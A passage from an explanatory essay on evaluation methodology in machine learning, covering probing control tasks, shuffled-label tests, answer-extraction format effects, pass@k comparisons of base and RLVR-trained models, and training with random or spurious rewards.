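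An evaluator who trained only the output table would have missed that computation. Training only the table is close to using an ordinary probe on a random network, and it scored 0.4% on new modular sums and 27.3% on ten-digit addition. A low score from a random-weight control shows that one method could not extract the ability, but it does not show that the layers contain nothing useful.

### When the probe learns the task

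A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, they train the probe on activations for many words, labeled as nouns, verbs and so on, and then test it on new sentences. The probe may score well because the activations represent parts of speech, or because they only identify the word and the probe has learned from its training labels that "river" is a noun.

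Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe could do the second. In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. "River" might become a verb and "quickly" a number. The language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

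selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the larger probe could learn random word labels almost as well as the real ones, its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units gave 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, generally didn't help.

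The same ELMo activations gave a selectivity of 26.0 points with one probe and 4.5 with the other, so selectivity does not measure how many points the language model contributed. Interpreting it that way would require the additivity assumption, which is no safer here than in the grammar experiments.

Control tasks can reveal a difference that a comparison with random weights misses. Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so by this comparison training the layers added only 0.3 points. But the probe learned random labels with 75.7% accuracy on the untrained network and 65.2% on ELMo's second layer, giving selectivities of 20.6 and 31.4 points. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, yet the probe identified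 parts of speech just as well, presumably because that layer gave it more useful information than word identity.

### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a probe that reads a property and one that learns the task. They argue that probing should estimate how much information the activations carry about the property. A weak probe can only underestimate this amount, so in their view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

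Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, which removes the ambiguity that makes context necessary. A lookup table can solve the task without any learned weights, by repeating each word's label from training and giving new words the most common label. If 95% of the test words appeared in training and the most common label is right for 10% of the others, the table scores 95.5%. High selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they ask why that is desirable, since people learn much of a language by memorising words.

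As an alternative they propose a control function, which strips the activations of some information before a second probe reads them. To remove context, they replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word. If *T* is the label, *R* the activation and *c*(*R*) the stripped version, the gain from context is

*G* = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H* is the uncertainty about the label that remains, in bits. For English parts of speech and the language model BERT, 0.39 bits remained with the word vectors and 0.23 with the activations, a gain of 0.16 bits out of an initial 3.61. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, which is impossible for the true quantity because stripping cannot add information. With limited data, the probe simply made worse use of the activations than of the word vectors.

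Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then measure properties of the language and nothing about the model. The same reasoning applies to almost any network with random weights, so information alone cannot show what training achieved. Researchers who want to know that have to ask how easily a probe can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues leave the definition of ease to future work. Selectivity is a crude substitute for that definition, but it does address ease of extraction.

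The two proposals may differ little in practice. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. He adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a different problem in *Probing via Prompting* when they ran control tasks on a pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They trained two ordinary probes and a prefix, which is a series of vectors placed before the text to prompt the model to give the label itself. If the probe alone learned the random labels, its accuracy on them should be about the same on either network. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

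| Method | Pretrained, real labels | Pretrained, random labels | Random weights, real labels | Random weights, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on random labels fell with all three methods, and it collapsed for the prefix. How well a probe can memorise therefore depends on the activations it receives as well as on its own size. The two controls also rank the methods in opposite ways. The prefix has the lowest selectivity on the pretrained model, 19.8 points, which suggests it learns a lot by itself. But it barely beats majority-class guessing (12.6%) on the random network, which suggests it learns almost nothing.

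Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude from the random-network control that the prefix mainly extracts what GPT-2 already represents. The 74.5% is evidence against this, because GPT-2 cannot have represented random labels before the prefix was trained. More likely, the prefix needs a working network to learn anything. If so, its failure on random weights is weak evidence of how much it learns on trained ones, and a random-weight control will understate what such a method learns by itself.

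The linear probe's 38.8% on the random GPT-2 is also far below the 96.3% that Hewitt and Liang measured on their untrained network. The models and probes differed in several ways, but one reason for the gap is probably that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 had no trained weights. Because "untrained" can mean such different baselines, a comparison is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which parts they randomised.

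### Shuffled labels

In a shuffled-label test, the evaluator keeps the activations and randomly reassigns the correct labels among the examples. The evaluator then trains the probe again, scores it on held-out examples, and repeats this many times. The scores show what the procedure produces when there is no relation to find. If *b* out of *N* shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

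*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *N*).

For REVE's seizure detection, 100 shuffles averaged 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.010. None reached the real score of 0.793, so *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a test on averaged recordings from 59 people with Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE scored 0.670. The shuffles averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and *p* was 0.099. With so few people, chance could therefore produce a score 17 points above 0.5.

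Evaluators have to shuffle labels between independent units. In the comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, 65 participants supplied 13,170 short segments of EEG, and all the segments from one person share a diagnosis. Zare shuffled the diagnoses between people. Shuffling them between segments would treat the segments as independent and make the spread of scores from shuffled labels far too narrow.

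Shuffled labels test for different problems than control tasks do. In a control task, a word keeps its random label in the test sentences, so a probe that memorised the label gets credit. When the evaluator shuffles labels across examples, memorising them does not help on new examples, and even a very powerful probe falls back to about chance. Shuffling can expose leaks between training and test data or a sample that is too small, but it cannot show whether a probe read a property from the network or learned the task itself.

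Shuffling the labels also cannot show that pretraining mattered. BIOT's score of 0.836 for Alzheimer's patients against healthy people easily passed this test, with shuffles averaging 0.503, but BIOT with random weights scored 0.835. The labels were related to the activations, but that relation did not depend on pretraining. Zare's classifiers could also tell which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000, and shuffling reduced this to about 0.5. If most of the patients in a study came from one hospital and most of the healthy people from another, a classifier could "detect" the disease from differences between the hospitals' recordings and still pass the test.

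### Controls that cannot fail

A control that scores 50% is reassuring only if it could have scored something else. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) looks for activations in video models that indicate whether a clip already contains the evidence needed to answer a question. One of its designs pairs each of two questions with each of two clips from the same video, where each clip contains the evidence for exactly one question. Any measure that ignores the question, such as brightness, gives a clip the same score whichever question it is paired with. If the two clips score 3 and 8, the two matching pairs score 3 and 8 and so do the two mismatched pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, as it would be for any other scores.

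This strengthens the design by preventing brightness or elapsed time from explaining the probe's AUROC of 0.727. But an AUROC of 0.500 for brightness adds no evidence, because arithmetic guarantees it. Ben-Ami and colleagues mark such values as true by construction and report a measured shuffle control alongside them. That control ranged from 0.484 to 0.578 across nine experiments. In the experiment where it reached 0.578, the probe's 0.827 has to be compared with 0.578 rather than 0.5.

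A measured control can also score well above 0.5 because the best of many values beats chance by luck, as the best of several prompts does. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, searched thousands of activation values for the one that best separated a concept's words from other words, then did the same for 100 random sets of 50 tokens. Depending on the model, the top 5% of the random sets scored above about 0.63 to 0.65, while real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88.

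## The base model as the baseline for its fine-tuned version

Unlike a network with random weights, a base model can often answer exam questions, so an evaluator has to measure its score properly before subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's. That score can easily come out too low, because pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Given an exam question, a base model may state its answer in the middle of a paragraph, write and answer further questions, or keep writing until it reaches the limit on output length. Its fine-tuned version has been trained to stop after answering and to put the answer where the grading program can read it. If the test suits only the fine-tuned version, the evaluator can mistake better formatting for greater knowledge.

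### Answers that the grading program misses

If an output without a readable answer counts as wrong, accuracy is the product of two numbers:

accuracy = share of outputs with a readable answer × accuracy among those outputs.

Fine-tuning can raise a benchmark score by making a model's answers easier to extract or by making them more accurate. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes a pilot that compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RLVR-trained version on 500 MMLU questions. The answer extractor, a program that looks for the final answer in a model's text, found one in 54.8% of the base model's outputs and 75.8% of the RLVR model's. Accuracy among those outputs was similar, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Multiplying the two rates gives overall scores of 30.6% and 43.0%. Higher accuracy on outputs with an extracted answer accounts for less than one point of the 12.4-point gain.

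Training can also make a model attempt questions that it previously left unanswered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models on factual questions. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters gave no readable answer to 2,492 questions, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left only 63 without one. On the questions that both attempted, the two models scored 17.4% and 17.1% respectively. Some of the extra attempts will have been right, so a model's total score can rise even if it is no more accurate on the questions it already attempted.

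### Settings to match

Testing both models under the same conditions removes some of these problems. At least six settings matter.

| Setting | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Only one model receives a request for the answer in the form that the extractor expects |
| Chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into turns) | The template may add instructions of its own or confuse a base model |
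| Solved examples | Examples show a model the answer format and may also help it solve the problem |
| Sampling | One model gets more tries, or a different temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words) |
| Token limit | A low limit cuts off the model that writes more before it answers |
| Answer extractor | The program recognises one model's way of stating an answer and misses the other's |

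Some of these differences are easy to overlook. The chat template of Qwen2.5-Math-7B contains a default instruction to put the final answer in a box, so the model receives that instruction even if the evaluator's own prompt leaves it out. According to Tu and colleagues, researchers also often report the RLVR model's success over many tries but give the base model only one or five. When Tu and colleagues reran published models under matched conditions, two small RLVR models' scores on AIME 2024 differed from the published ones by 7.87 and 6.14 points.

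Testing two models under identical settings can still favour one of them. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base and RLVR models the same prompt and left out solved examples because these might help the base model reason. But for mathematics, this was usually the prompt that the RLVR model had been trained with.

Changing the first word of a base model's answers can raise its score considerably. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base and its RLVR version on 120 AIME problems with the same prompt, temperature and limit of 8,192 tokens. The base model averaged 10.00% on a single try and the RLVR model 19.32%. The RLVR model consistently began its answers with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues started the base model's answers with that word and let it write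 the rest, its score rose to 13.23%, which is 35% of the gain from training. One word can hardly teach a model competition mathematics, so this part of the gain came from eliciting ability the base model already had.

The right settings therefore depend on the claim. To measure how much fine-tuning improves answers to a particular prompt, an evaluator should give both models that prompt. To show that fine-tuning added an ability, the evaluator should search for the prompt that works best for the base model.

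### Starting scores in seven papers

In the essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers reported for their models before training. They compared each score with the developer's official figure or with a standardised evaluation by other researchers. In most of the papers, the reported score was well below the comparison figure. In several, even the score after training was lower than the properly measured score before it.

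One of the seven, a paper on random and other uninformative rewards, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 64.3% in the standardised evaluation, and 63.6% and 64.8% in two other papers. The first paper reported a gain of 28.8 points after training with rewards for correct answers, which implies a final score of about 78%. If the model really started at 64.3%, the gain is about 14 points.

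This correction changes only one of the two scores. A reader of the essay objected that better settings might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case the gain would stay at about 29. Subtracting the scores is safe only if the measurement error is the same for both models, which is the additivity assumption. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu agreed that someone should run both models under the same settings, but as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained models. The reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, which fits the evidence better than the stronger charge that the training did nothing.

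Some of the official scores also came from prompts with solved examples, while some of the trained models had answered without them. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu concede that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least help more than a few examples in the prompt, which are easy to add. This is a reasonable demand if the claim is that training added an ability, but too strict if the claim is only that the model now answers well without examples.

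### The same outputs, read by two programs

Lyu avoided correcting only one model's score by generating outputs from both models and running different extractors on the same outputs. Many extractors for mathematics look for a box, a typesetting command that marks the final result. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B answered a question about a runner's average speed by writing that the correct answer was B, and its RLVR version put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that checks only for a box marks only the RLVR version correct.

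Lyu defines three quantities:

reported gain = RLVR accuracy − base accuracy, both read by an extractor from public code,

fixed-extractor gain = the same difference, read by one extractor that accepts an answer in the box or in the text,

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain.

The fixed extractor looks for an option letter in a box, after phrases such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. If it finds none, the output counts as wrong, whichever model produced it. On 500 questions from ARC, the reported gain was 30.6 points and the fixed-extractor gain was 9.8. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain, were format gain.

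The table shows the gain that each extractor found in those same outputs.

| Where the extractor looks | Gain from RLVR |
|---|---|
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |
| The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Fixed extractor | +9.8 |
| Only the box | +30.6 |

Even 9.8 points probably overstates the gain from fine-tuning. The base model often wrote out the chosen option on its own line, which the fixed extractor does not recognise. The extractor that also takes letters from the text found 43 more correct answers this way, raising the base model's score from 78.4% to 87.0%. When language models graded 80 answers from each model, both scored 90.0%.

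Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons, each combining a pair of models, a benchmark, a prompt and an extractor. The comparisons covered four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC, which are outside the mathematics that the RLVR models trained on. The average reported gain was 22.5 points and the average fixed-extractor gain was 4.0, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. Among outputs with a readable answer, 29.5% of those from base models contained a box, compared with 66.9% of those from RLVR models. On free-form mathematics problems, where both kinds of model boxed nearly all their answers, the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

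The 82% figure is fairly robust. Lyu included only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, which favours cases where an extractor exaggerated the gain. But the share was still 79% across all 100 comparisons where the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' outputs, and 77% when language models replaced the fixed extractor on a sample of 2,720 responses.

However, the figure does not show how much of any published gain came from format. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers had not used them for. Extractors that read the box first produced nearly all of the reported gain. All four RLVR models also came from one family of releases.

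The result was very different for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with an RLVR method called DAPO. Format gain was only 2.1% of the reported gain across nine comparisons. Lyu had declared beforehand that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The 32B base model already used a box in 99.2% of its outputs when the prompt asked for one, so training could do little to improve its format.

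But most of the weight in the 2.1% comes from a prompt that did not ask for a box. With that prompt, one box-only extractor found an answer in at most 3% of the base model's outputs and in 12% to 19% of the RLVR model's. The gains measured from those few boxed answers were 9.8 to 12.2 points. The fixed extractor found answers in most of both models' outputs, and the gains were 10.4 to 12.8 points. The two sets of gains are similar even though they are based on different answers. These results are good evidence that RLVR can bring real gains on these benchmarks, but the low format share does not show that the box-only extractor was reliable.

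A fixed extractor can also fail. In a pilot on 100 questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59% with one such extractor and its RLVR version scored 40%, an apparent loss of 19 points. The extractor had found answers in 80 of the base model's outputs but only 53 of the RLVR model's, and accuracy among those was 73.8% and 75.5%. Training had moved the answers to parts of the output that the extractor did not cover. On the same outputs, a box-only extractor showed no change because it could not extract answers from either model's responses. Another showed a gain of five points because it returned the whole response when it found no box, and the program then graded the first character, so a response beginning with "Answer" counted as option A.

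Since accuracies on readable outputs are similar, the 19-point difference is not evidence of a loss. The Llama model may still have lost something, because the 53 questions may have been easier than the 80. An evaluator can spot such cases by reporting, for both models, the share of outputs in which the extractor found an answer.

### Giving every model the same practice

Better extractors help only when the model's output contains an answer. A base model may also do badly because its training included few tasks like those in the test, such as choosing among lettered options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call practice with such tasks "training on the test task". It differs from cheating because the training data need not include any test questions. Developers provide this practice when they mix question-and-answer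 data into pretraining, so even two base models may differ greatly in how much they have had.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose November 2023 as the dividing line because developers' reports from about then on began to mention such practices. Newer models may also score higher because developers spent more computing power on them, so the researchers used a regression to separate the two:

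*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + noise.

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute and *r* is the chance score. Below the threshold *c*ₑ, an older model scores at chance, and above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of *C* at a rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

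The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data for each test. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards θ was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant.

They also recreated the gap by fine-tuning a copy of each older model on the practice data and comparing the copies with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the advantage of newer models. After further training on the practice data for both groups, the difference shrank to 0.6 points. This shows that training on such data is enough to produce a gap of the observed size, though newer models may still differ from older ones in other ways.

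Some of the evidence on MMLU does not depend on fine-tuning. The researchers tested the models without listing the options, by checking which answer text each model assigned the highest probability after the question. In this format, newer models' advantage fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. On ARC and the common-sense test HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, which raised it to 12.0 and 11.4 points, respectively. The newer models' advantage seems to have come from skill with the multiple-choice format rather than greater knowledge.

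Practice also changes which models seem to lack an ability. Older models scored near chance on MMLU until pretraining compute reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, their scores began to rise at about a twentieth of that compute. On GSM8K, giving 56 models the same practice changed their ranks by an average of 7.7 places, and one model moved 21 places.

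The same remedy works for a base model and its fine-tuned version. In the pharmacology example, the developer could train both on the medieval history questions before testing them. The base model trained on those questions is the trained control from that example. Training the fine-tuned model on them too makes it less likely that its lead is due to a difference in familiarity with the format.

#### Practice or teaching?

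However, practice may teach the skill that the test is meant to measure. Two students who score the same after a long French course may have started with very different knowledge of French. 600,000 mathematics examples contain about 200 million tokens, enough to teach a model a good deal about solving word problems. The gap on GSM8K may have closed because the older models learned mathematics that the newer ones had already learned.

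The objection is weaker for MMLU, because its gap nearly disappeared without any fine-tuning once the researchers stopped listing the answer options. The practice questions meant for MMLU also closed the gaps on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag, which further weakens the objection. GSM8K has no comparable test, so the experiment cannot separate familiarity with word problems from skill in solving them.

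Fine-tuning left the differences due to pretraining compute in place. The regression on pretraining compute explained 98.9% of the variation in MMLU scores after fine-tuning, compared with 94.3% before, and 95.8% of the variation in GSM8K scores, compared with 90.1% before.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues want to compare what models can do after equal preparation, so the practice they give can teach content too. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers let every athlete do. This approach suits a buyer choosing between two models to fine-tune, but it does not show whether a model had an ability before fine-tuning. To test that, an evaluator should use as little practice as possible, on material from another subject, and check how quickly the score rises, as Donoway and colleagues do with their information measure.

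### Many tries for the base model

Another way to look for an ability in a base model is to let it try many times. Yue and colleagues used pass@*k* (at least one success in *k* tries) to test whether RLVR gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. They allowed both models up to 16,384 tokens per answer and sampled them at the same temperature. The RLVR models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up as *k* rose to the tens or hundreds, then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

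Lucky guesses also raise pass@*k*, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. For each model, they looked at GSM8K problems that it solved in less than 5% of its tries. The base model reached at least one correct answer through valid reasoning on 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model did so on 23 of 25. The results on AIME 2024 were less reassuring, at five of six for the base model and four of six for the RLVR model. The two models' curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

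Two further checks strengthen the result. An RLVR model's answers vary less, which puts it at a disadvantage over many tries, so Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. It still fell behind the base model. They also tested a model trained by distillation, which means it learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. That model stayed above its base model at every number of tries, so the comparison can detect a gain in coverage.

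Another argument of theirs is less convincing. They measured how predictable the RLVR model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ)),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p*(*y*ₜ) the base model's probability for token *t*, given the problem and the text before it. The RLVR model's answers had low perplexity, like those the base model tends to write itself. But this test covered only two problems, and an average over thousands of tokens says little about a few decisive ones.

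Zhang and colleagues had the base model write an answer but inserted the RLVR model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised the score on a single try from 10.00% to 18.44%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. When they instead inserted the base model's own top token at such positions, after the same opening word, the score reached only 14.74%.

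This is also weak evidence that the base model already had the ability, although it generated 96% of the text. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RLVR model supplied about 250 tokens per answer, all at points where the two models disagreed. That many corrections can be enough to produce a right answer that the base model would not have reached alone.

#### Why the curves cross

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It treats a model as choosing among solution strategies shared across problems. Once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. If the loss reaches the hardest problems, the base model has a higher pass@*k* than the fine-tuned model at large *k*.

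For example, suppose algebra solves 90 problems out of 100 and drawing a diagram solves the other ten. A base model that uses each strategy half the time scores 50% on one try and nearly 100% on 16. If training makes it choose algebra 99% of the time, whatever the problem, it scores 89.2% on one try. On 16 tries it still solves the 90 algebra problems, but it has only a 15% chance of solving each of the other ten, so its total is about 91.5%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it scores lower than the base model on 16 tries. The example assumes that the model cannot learn which strategy suits which problem. A model that learned this would improve on both measures.

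The crossing therefore shows that the trained model lost some coverage. It does not show that the model gained none, because pass@*k* reports only the balance. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, build their reply to Yue and colleagues on this point. In a typical training run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds and the true success rate is 1/8, then

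pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.

Further training on such a problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and stop it from solving other problems. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. In one run, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then restricted training to problems on which all eight attempts had failed. On difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on problems that the model could already solve lowered it, and the decline was larger the more often the model already solved them. This experiment is the best evidence in their reply, because changing only the training problems reversed the result.

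This arithmetic is slightly too simple, because one success in eight can be luck. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 4% of the time, but its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%, so it could still improve.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes could also be due to luck. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.2%, it will fail all 256 tries about 60% of the time, and a second batch of 256 will have about a 40% chance of solving the problem. To count new abilities, an evaluator should run a fresh batch of tries on the base model and count only the RLVR model's successes beyond those in that batch.

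#### Where reinforcement learning moved the limit

Other work finds gains even at large *k*. Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 method whose developers trained for much longer than usual and reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach. The largest gains came where the base model had struggled. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes RLVR on a trillion-parameter base model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper concludes that RLVR first expands what a model can solve and then makes the model more reliable.

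Better answer formatting could also explain the early rise. Lyu cites a report from Xiaomi's language model team that the first steps of reinforcement learning mainly adapted the team's model to the answer extractor. If a base model hardly ever states its answer to some problems in a form the extractor can read, better formatting will raise even pass@1024. Running a second extractor on the early outputs would help distinguish the two explanations.

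Tasks that involve several steps with outside tools may also differ from mathematics problems. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the base model did slightly better than the model trained with reinforcement learning on one category of such tasks with a single try, at 36.3% against 33.5%. With 64 tries, the model trained with reinforcement learning led by 81% to 77%, and a model trained on examples instead reached 73%. The study found no systematic difference on ordinary mathematics problems. The tool-use results are the opposite of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, but they had suggested that interaction with an environment might supply the new experience that current RLVR lacks.

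The dispute is partly about how often a model must succeed before it counts as able to solve a problem. If a base model solves a problem in three of 1,000 tries, RLVR did not create that solution from nothing. But someone who cannot check the answers cannot tell which three are right, so the reliability that RLVR adds is most of what matters to them. The required success rate also affects how training methods rank. Dragoi and colleagues found that requiring a minimum success rate on each problem ranked popular RLVR methods differently from either pass@1 or pass@*k* at large *k*.

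If RLVR only sharpened the base model's existing preferences, sharpening them without training should produce the same gain. Zhang and colleagues tried this with power sampling, which makes likely answers much more likely by drawing whole answers with probability proportional to *p*₀(*y*)⁴, where *p*₀(*y*) is the base model's probability of answer *y*. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.10% to 73.45%, far below the RLVR model's 84.37%, and brought no consistent gain on AIME.

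The result counts against the idea that RLVR merely favours whatever the base model already finds most probable. RLVR could still be eliciting abilities the base model already has, because it favours answers that earn a reward, including right answers that the base model rarely gives. The sampling procedure also worked poorly on long answers. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so a better sampler might recover more of the gain.

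Higher accuracy does not always require a loss of coverage. With a single try at each AIME problem, the base model with inserted RLVR tokens and the RLVR model itself scored within a percentage point of each other. With 256 tries, the base model with inserted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model.

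## Reinforcement learning with uninformative rewards as a control

Comparing a trained model's score with its base model's shows how much the model improved during RLVR, but not whether the rewards caused the improvement. During training, the model also writes thousands of long answers and its weights change hundreds of times, which could affect its score whatever the rewards measure. To isolate the effect of the rewards, an evaluator can train a control with the same base model, questions and settings, but with rewards that carry no information about whether the answers are correct.

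### How rewards change a model

In each step of RLVR, the model generates several answers to each question, often 16. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in rewarded answers more probable and those in unrewarded answers less probable. The updated model generates the answers for the next step.

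Most of the experiments on uninformative rewards use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others to the same question. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer's tokens more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

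Now suppose a coin toss decides each reward. On average, two of the four right answers and six of the twelve wrong ones earn a 1, so the probability of a right answer is as likely to go down as up. The same is true for a good model, because although most of its rewarded answers are right, most of its penalised answers are too.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that rewards drawn independently of the answers and of everything earlier in training carry no information about correctness. Their argument is that if the answer key were replaced with a different one and the random draws stayed the same, training would run in the same way. This holds only if nobody uses the key to make training decisions. An evaluator who trains 16 models with random rewards and keeps the one with the best test score has used the key to choose the model.

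### Five rewards for one base model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on the same mathematics questions and changed only the reward. The base model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | The answer in the key | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | The most common of the base model's own 64 answers | +27.1 |
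| Incorrect label | The same, but only on questions where that answer is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with something in a box | +13.8 |

The gain from random rewards was 74% as large as the gain from true ones. The probability of a reward hardly mattered. Rewarding one answer in a thousand or 70% of them eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, but rewarding none left the score unchanged.

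Only the random reward is completely uninformative. The format reward teaches a model to box its answer, which can raise a score by itself. An incorrect label is often close to the right answer, so a model may need mostly correct reasoning to reach it. Such labels also need checking, because some may be correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) re-verifies model-written "noisy" labels for this reason. The paper also tests random labels, such as an integer from 1 to 1,000. These are a different control from random rewards because a model would rarely match such a label, so nearly all its rewards would be zero and GRPO would have few differences in reward to learn from.

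Oddly, random rewards beat format rewards, which carry more information. The order may not be stable. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gave earlier figures in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, with gains of 19.8 points from format rewards and 15.8 from random ones.

On AIME 2024, true rewards raised the score by 15.3 points, and the format, incorrect and random rewards each raised it by about 10. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, true rewards were clearly best, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so differences below about two points mean little.

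Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from true rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct benefited from true rewards and majority votes, but the spurious rewards did not improve it and sometimes made it worse.

### Habits that training can strengthen

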